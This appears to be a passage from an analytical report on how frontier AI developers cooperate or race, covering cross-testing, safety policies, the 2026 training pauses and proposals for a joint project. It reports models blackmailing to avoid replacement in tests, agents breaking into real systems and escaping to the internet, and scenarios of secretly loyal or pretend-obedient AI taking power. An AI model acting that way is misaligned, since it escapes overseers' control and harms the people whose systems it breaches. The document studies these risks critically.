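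*OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) goes further than the documents in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman neither repeated nor withdrew the promise to step aside, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the assist clause intact. He also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles changed, so if he meant to abolish the clause, he broke that commitment to transparency in the same document.

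But the clause has less legal support than it used to. Before the restructuring of October 2025, the operating agreement for OpenAI's business put the mission and "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" ahead of profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. The promise to assist a rival was one of those principles. The directors must now put the mission first only on safety and security, and the mission is a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. They could treat helping a rival as a safety decision and disregard the cost to shareholders, but they could also decide that humanity would benefit more if OpenAI won. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it changes its mission, but it could probably drop the assist clause without changing that sentence.

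The documents therefore best support the view that the clause survives as a public statement, but that OpenAI has given no sign of planning to act on it and outsiders could not easily force it to. OpenAI's conduct also supports this view. Two months before Altman published the principles, Anthropic was in serious trouble for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

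### The Frontier Model Forum and the tests of 2025

Rival developers have cooperated more easily when none of them had to give up a product. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members and several philanthropists set up a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety research. OpenAI raised about ten thousand times that amount in February 2026.

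The forum's more useful achievement is probably a March 2025 agreement in which members undertook to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. A developer gives up little by sending such a warning, which can reach a competitor before an attacker does. But developers can only warn others about problems they have noticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not realise that its models were attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face said so.

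In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the same APIs that customers use, with some external safeguards relaxed so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their results on the same day in late August.

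Anthropic and OpenAI each found faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much too readily helped simulated users with plainly harmful projects, including making drugs and planning terrorist attacks. It found that o3, which reasons at length before answering, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. On questions designed to elicit invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and were wrong more often. Anthropic also put models from both companies in an invented scenario where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing someone, and all of them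 tried it at least sometimes.

The results are credible partly because each company published some that were favorable to its competitor. They also show the value of a second tester, since developers tend to test for the failures they already have in mind. But all the models were already on sale, so neither company could have used the exercise to stop the other from releasing a dangerous one. A warning would be most valuable before release, when a developer also has the most to hide.

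Between the tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's programming tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that evaluating rivals' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety testing, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise. Both companies were probably sincere, but the distinction between evaluating a model and competing with it is hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how well a rival's model writes code can use that knowledge to assess the model or to build a better one.

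### The testing pact that the companies abandoned

The two companies nearly made the arrangement more formal. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had been close to an agreement even before that summer's cybersecurity incidents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a summary of that reporting, which said the companies had got as far as drawing up contracts before abandoning the deal "for unknown reasons".

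Ehsan suggests some reasons a company might want such a pact but still walk away. A tester learns where its rival's model is weak and what its safeguards miss. It also collects the model's answers, which it could use to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). The developer being tested takes on these risks immediately, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer model.

Liability is another obstacle. Musk proposed a similar scheme that month and said that if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". He saw this as a strength because the threat of a lawsuit would make the company take the warning seriously. A company's lawyers might see it as a reason not to invite the warning. Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing will not last, because the first company to join creates a written record of its own risks that companies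 staying out avoid.

That seems right for unreleased models, but the 2025 exercise shows that companies will accept some exposure when their models are already public. A rival tester also gains from any delay it causes, so the developer will suspect its warnings even when they are justified, a problem Ehsan does not mention. The tester might instead be too lenient if it wanted to avoid a quarrel or expected its own model to be tested next. Suleyman nonetheless called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Microsoft has invested in both companies and would benefit if each caught the other's mistakes.

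An outside evaluator avoids much of this because it has no model of its own to improve or sell. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, to review their security incidents. In September, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

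Altman agreed on the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply, in which he called the commitment "a great idea" and said that OpenAI would make it too. This is one of the clearest examples of a rival following Anthropic's lead, and it happened much faster than safety frameworks spread after 2023. It is less clear how much Anthropic's example influenced the decision, because Altman added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and OpenAI had just had the worst accident in the industry. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

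### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Each of the three leading developers has a written policy on when its models are too dangerous to release without more protection, and each has left itself some freedom in case its rivals are less careful.

OpenAI was the most specific about how a rival's release could change its own safety requirements. In April 2025 it added to its Preparedness Framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened. It must then announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that if a competitor already sells a model that can help people make a biological weapon, OpenAI protects hardly anyone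 by holding back its own.

This argument is sound for a single decision, but less so as a general rule. If every company promised to stay somewhat safer than the least careful one, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. The argument also depends on the harm already being done, but a second dangerous model could add to it, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk has gone up.

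Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required it to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. In the version adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promised to "delay" development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new version, Anthropic can continue with a model it cannot make safe enough if its leaders do not think it is ahead, although it has to publish regular reports on the risks.

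Anthropic's rule is to slow down if it is ahead, which is when restraint would achieve the most, because a pause by a developer in second place leaves the leader free to continue. But when several companies are close together, each can honestly believe that another is ahead, and then the rule binds none of them. OpenAI's assist clause, a promise to stop competing if it were losing, has the same difficulty. In principle the two promises fit together well. If Anthropic were clearly ahead, it would slow down and OpenAI would help it, but neither company has proposed this.

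Google DeepMind kept the most freedom in its commitments. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It set no test for deciding that others had fallen short and, unlike OpenAI, did not promise to stay more careful than they were. The condition is reasonable because one company's excellent security does little good if thieves can steal equally dangerous model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from another. But if Google and its rivals all wait for each other, none of them will adopt the protections.

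All three policies follow from the idea, also found in the models of racing, that one company's restraint achieves little by itself. They do not require a company to weaken anything, and a company can always be more careful than its policy requires, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were in the summer of 2026.

### The pauses of August 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Five days later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had intentionally given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)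 blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by pausing training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company did not stop all training or withdraw anything from sale. It announced the pause on 31 August, so competitors could not have reacted during it. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks.

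*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. Either Anthropic had not followed the rules, or the rules had failed to anticipate this kind of accident. Its admission that its operational security had failed suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right.

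The companies spent the time making similar repairs. OpenAI installed monitors meant to alert its safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, and to pause the model automatically if the staff could not resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks any action resembling an escape from a test and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The companies seem to have done this work separately, although each could learn from what the other published.

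Whether the two pauses amounted to cooperation is debatable. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. But each company had just lost control of its own models, which gave it an obvious reason to stop regardless of what its competitors did. Nolan thought the two companies were competing to appear more attentive to safety without losing customers.

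Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A company cannot safely match a rival's pause if it cannot predict the pause or check that it is real. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI happened to pause at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other, but they could not have counted on that timing.

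### Agreements in the autumn

Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if that attack "had happened to them". The next step he proposed, after outside evaluators, was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

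Three days later OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Lehane compared this to airlines and aircraft makers helping each other to prevent accidents, and thought it needed no exemption from competition law (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施*). The other two companies did not immediately comment. Amodei had written that some coordination on pace would be legally difficult without government support, but joint safety work carries much less legal risk.

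The comparison with aviation flatters AI developers, because airlines share accident reports under regulators who can ground their aircraft, and no airline expects to dominate the world by being first with a new plane. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but objected to the industry policing itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A common limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve any lead Anthropic had. Karpf's point is a good reason for the government to set the limits, as Amodei also asked, but it does not show that limits are a bad idea.

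Governments endorsed cooperation only in general terms. The White House accord of September set no limit on the pace of AI development. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

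The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A promise to share warnings can still do some good without them, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both experienced incidents worth reporting. A promise to slow down would be much harder to keep without Google, which has more of its own money and computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's absence does not prove that it opposes cooperation, because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and Lehane had named it as a partner in September. Its absence does suggest that companies choose the forms of cooperation that suit them.

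### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its work on alignment, which aims to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects that included alignment, and kept selling its current models.

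An accident had forced the pause in August, but this time Anthropic slowed down in advance and by itself, which its own policy suggests it should do only when it is ahead. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the call for coordinated limits, because it reduces Anthropic's lead, which a common limit would protect. Anthropic was, however, in an unusually good position to wait, since its listing less than two weeks earlier had left it with plenty of money.

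Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit, and the delay is small. If Anthropic finished such a model every four months and would otherwise have used it in that research immediately, the wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%. It would achieve more if staff used the time to look for problems and could extend the wait if they found any.

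Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wanted other companies to follow. Altman and Brockman responded the same day with an essay proposing shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The proposals applied to everyone and did not include a matching delay. In September, however, OpenAI had put off training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Each company has slowed down at least twice since July, and only Anthropic's second delay did not follow an accident.

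*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as part of a larger defence of the race to the top. In recruitment, Amodei writes, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible, since a few hundred researchers are valuable enough to change what their employers do. It probably works best for practices that researchers notice and like, which might not include a long delay to a model they wanted to build.

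Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade, because he thinks even the best current practice is far from adequate, and because Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei would answer that such an example has less influence. But the case for accepting the extra speed then depends on how much more influence the leader has, which Amodei does not estimate.

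He does not expect examples to be enough, and in the same essay he calls for laws requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his proposal for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety. Such a law would remove the excuse that all three companies have written into their policies, because no rival could lawfully go ahead. It would also have to allow for much longer delays than any so far, including the six weeks Anthropic has offered. In Gan's model, three companies bound by a common rule would take more than four years longer to finish than three companies racing.

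## One joint project or several competing ones

A law like the one Amodei proposes would restrain every frontier developer but leave them all in business. A more drastic remedy for racing is to merge them into a centralised project, a single joint effort usually backed by one or more governments. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015 because he wanted Google to have a competitor, but later writers have used the name for a centralised project that would have no competitors, at least in its own country.

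*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what an American version of such a project might look like. The government would use the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme in 2024.

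Others would prefer an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments founded. CERN shows that governments can share the cost of a very large machine. But its members gave up little by joining, because none could have made much money or gained much military power from the results on its own.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might build AGI together. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies can prepare for very capable AI, describes the series as work in progress. On its podcast, researchers Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss the precedent of Intelsat, the international organisation that built a shared network of communications satellites. Under that model, AGI would be commercial infrastructure, and a US-led coalition would have to agree on who could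 join and how members voted.

### Less racing and better security

The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, and in most models of racing, fewer teams mean less risk. But Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and a government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. A merger would also remove competitors' reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in each other's systems.

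A merged project could put all of the industry's safety staff to work on the same systems. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built alarms for misbehaving agents, apparently without sharing the work. A merged team could have built them once and spent the time saved on another problem.

Pooling the companies' chips might also give the project a larger lead over China, and so more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work would be especially valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard partly so that it could use some of its lead this way.

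Forethought is doubtful about a single joint project. China might merge its own projects in response, and a large government programme could become slow and bureaucratic. If its founders had justified the project as the way to beat China, it would also be politically difficult to stop when stopping mattered.

Security is a better argument for merging. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer loses its lead and dangerous abilities spread. A single project would need fewer separate security systems and have better access to government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought concludes that a merger would be more likely to keep weights from less skilled thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger reason to try.

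One project would not necessarily be easier to hold to account than five, because the closer it was to the government, the less independent the government would be as its overseer. OpenAI has a similar problem, since the directors of its nonprofit mostly supervise themselves.

### What a merger would remove

If there were only one project, outsiders would have nothing comparable to check its safety claims against. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each found faults in the other's. Government inspectors could do some of this checking, but Forethought points out that a merger would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing.

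A single project could also be a single point of failure. If its researchers trusted a faulty safety method, nobody else at the frontier would be using a different one. This argument works for mistakes that people can survive and learn from, but having several developers also creates more chances to make a mistake that nobody could undo.

A merger would concentrate power in other ways too. Competing companies have to sell good models to keep their customers, but a sole project could keep its best models for itself. Forethought considers this a serious loss for everyone else, because future models might do far more for people than a chatbot can. The project's founders could require it to let private companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it from lobbying or investing in the media, but someone could later repeal those rules.

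Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though it stresses that it is very uncertain. This guess relies on its judgements that regulation can control the worst racing between Western companies and that concentrated power is a bigger worry than the accidents a merger might prevent. Its researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% and has little faith in regulators could accept most of their analysis and still want a merger. Forethought also says it would change its mind if it turned out that only a single project could be made secure.

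### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a more specific account of the "AGI dictatorship" that some OpenAI founders worried about early on. A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can limit what the dictator does by refusing to cooperate. If AI and robots could replace all these people, a dictator would need only the machines to obey.

This obedience could be built in openly. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

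AI systems could also be obedient to someone in secret. An AI developer's chief executive might replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, which an army might eventually buy. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, though none could carry out a plan like this.

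Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack military equipment or plan a takeover. They would not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

A single project would make a coup easier. No competitor would have the skill to find a loyalty hidden in the project's AI, and its leaders would not need to sell their best model to keep up with rivals. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, and to protect any project they do create against coups. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to seize power.

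The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, but not that people can control it. Forethought warns that plotters might stage a coup using systems that, unknown to them, were only pretending to obey and would later seize power for themselves. A country could make such a coup much harder by keeping enough people in its army and government, or by using AI that reliably refused illegal orders and that no leader could secretly retrain. Having several developers helps only if those outside the plot are capable enough to detect it and independent enough to report it, because each extra developer also adds a chief executive who might be tempted to seize power.

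### How rival governments might respond

Hendrycks and colleagues have a different objection to an American monopoly, which is that China would not let it succeed. If the project worked, China would be at America's mercy, and if the project lost control of its AI, China would suffer along with everyone else. China could begin by spying on the project, then tamper with training data, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data centres could make them take three to five times as long to build and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

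The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. It predicts that the situation will deter any country from trying to dominate the others through AI.

For this to work, governments must notice a threatening project, take it seriously and be able to disable it without starting a war that would be worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question the last two conditions. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, although an obvious and sudden leap in AI could change that.

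Even if deterrence works, it is an argument against seeking dominance, whether or not companies merge. China would have much the same reason to sabotage OpenAI if OpenAI were about to give the United States control of the world. Deterrence is also a weak argument against an international laboratory that included China, since China would have less reason to sabotage its own project. Hendrycks and colleagues say little about this option, mostly because policymakers have shown less interest in it.

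*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing defeats itself. That case mainly assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, a rival would have good reason to attack the project or steal from it. The paper also argues that only a very sudden leap in ability would give such an advantage, and that AI would be hardest to control during such a leap. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

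None of this means that a country should hold back alone. In one example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, even though this risks human extinction.

The two countries would do better if each could trust the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with made-up payoffs:

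| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2 | 0 |
| Only China races | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. The countries could therefore keep an agreement even if their inspections were far from perfect.

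The result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were 12, racing would be worth 1 + 11p, which is always more than 10p, so neither country would hold back however much it trusted the other. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore requires that even the winner of a race end up much worse off than it would have been without one. A government confident in its engineers and its constitution might disagree that winning would leave it worse off.

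Inspectors must also be able to detect a project. Katzke and Futerman think the huge data centres would reveal one, but acknowledge that cheaper or more scattered training could make it easier to hide. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues add a more practical reply to Aschenbrenner, who assumes that the United States would use its lead to make AI safe. They point out that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says people linked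 to the United States created and spread nearly all of the story that China is racing.

If they are right, an American Manhattan Project meant to win a race with China might start that race. Their evidence about China comes mainly from its public statements and actions, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. Proof of such a programme would weaken their case for restraint, but it would not make superintelligence easier to control.

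### Whether a leader could keep its lead

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead long enough to allow time for safety work, and the fear of a coup is greatest if one project stays well ahead. But rivals have several ways to catch up. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country could steal a model's weights and close much of the gap at little cost, and that even the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, would also limit a leader's power as long as they stayed close behind the best closed ones.

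If a merged Western project was three months ahead of a Chinese rival and stopped for six months, a rival that kept its pace would catch up halfway through the pause and be three months ahead by the end. Even the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. With a lead that short, merging the American companies would give them little time for safety unless it also made them much faster or China agreed to slow down too.

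If the leader stopped, however, the rival might slow down because it would have fewer new models and published ideas to learn from. A secretive project could deny its followers this help without stopping.

A lead of a few months could also matter much more if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then have weapons or hacking tools that its followers could not match in time.

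A short lead therefore gives some protection against a monopoly while progress is steady, but that protection is unreliable if progress suddenly accelerates. A short lead is also bad for safety, because the leader cannot pause for long without losing its lead.

### Strengthening everyone's defences

If dangerous abilities spread within months of their discovery, people will need protection from AI that others control. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes building that protection first. He argues for speeding up technology in general but favouring tools that help people defend themselves over tools for attack. The "d" stands for several words, including "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic". Gitcoin's *d/acc Market Map* surveys projects that fit the idea, including work on biosecurity, cryptography and more resilient manufacturing.

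Brockman's early theory for OpenAI was that many AI agents of similar ability would keep each other in check. Buterin's version is more plausible because it also relies on defenses, such as vaccines and secure computers, that protect people even from a stronger attacker. Buterin's version also avoids giving one project the power to protect everybody, which is the same power a coup leader would want.

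However, defence has to be possible, affordable and ready before the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, and they would restrict access to AI that could help with either. If they are right, spreading such AI widely would help attackers more than defenders, at least until defences were ready. Rendall and colleagues think that researchers still need to establish whether anyone can shift the advantage to defenders.

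Besides defence, Buterin proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and building a worldwide "soft pause" into industrial-scale hardware, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. A pause might buy time for defences to catch up, but it fits awkwardly into a decentralised plan because whoever decided when to use it would have a great deal of power.

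### How 272 experts rated racing and concentrated power

Merging developers would probably reduce one danger and increase another, so it matters how large each is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

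For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights and democracy on a similar scale. They did this once assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

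| Risk | Chance of catastrophe as things stood | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |

The two risks were about equally serious as things stood, since their intervals overlap almost completely. The experts expected pragmatic efforts to cut the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One expert wrote that concentration of power is hard to reverse because the companies building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included concentrated power, which ranked second after weapons and cyberattacks.

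This modestly supports Forethought's view that governments can reduce racing without a merger, and that concentrated power would be harder to fix. But the experts were not comparing one project with several. The category for competition covered races between countries, which a merger of American companies might make worse. The category for concentrated power covered both inequality and coups, and a merger that shared its profits widely could reduce inequality while making a coup more likely.

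The percentages deserve less trust than the comparison. The survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than the new investment OpenAI alone announced in February 2026. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists in AI risk tend to give higher estimates than people with a good record of forecasting, and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Experts rated only subjects they knew, so different groups rated the two risks, and each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The experts may have imagined quite different policies when they read the word "pragmatic", and they answered before the accidents and pauses of 2026.

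### Between one project and many

Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One of its suggestions is to centralise only part of the work. A joint project would do the first, most expensive stage of training and test the results for safety. It would then have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would end the race to train the largest model and still give customers a choice. But the companies would all be building on the same model, so any hidden flaw or loyalty in it could end up in all their products. The joint project would also still hold the most capable AI.

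Another suggestion is to keep several developers but require them to get a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. Developers could still check each other's claims, and if the body could detect cheating, none would have to fear that a rival was secretly going ahead. The body would have a veto but no powerful model of its own, so its leaders would be less able to seize power than the leaders of a joint project.

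A government could still abuse the veto by approving its friends' models quickly and keeping its critics waiting. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that this worry is plausible, and a judge's decision to suspend one of the sanctions shows why developers would need a right of appeal. A national body also could not bind foreign developers, so its rules would have to allow for foreign competition until other countries adopted similar rules.

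Governments could also limit how far ahead any developer gets. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to offer its rivals cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its top model. This would keep other developers from falling very far behind, which should make a coup harder. But it would also spread dangerous abilities sooner and leave the leader less time to pause, so the rule makes more sense for people who worry more about concentrated power than about accidents or terrorism.

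None of this requires public ownership. A government worried about national security can use defence contracts or partnerships with private companies, and inspectors can work inside a privately owned company. Forethought wants legislatures as well as the executive to have enough technical staff to understand what developers are doing. That would help with the problem of a government inspecting its own project, because the president would not control everyone who knew how the AI worked.

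Sharing safety research is the least demanding form of cooperation. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even though the two countries were enemies. They would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international meetings on AI safety.

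Sharing safety research would not slow anyone down, and Gan's model suggests that developers would use some of the extra safety to go faster. It might not prevent a coup either, since AI that reliably does what its owners want would also be useful to a coup leader. But a country or company can start by publishing its own results, without waiting for a treaty, a merger or a rival's consent.
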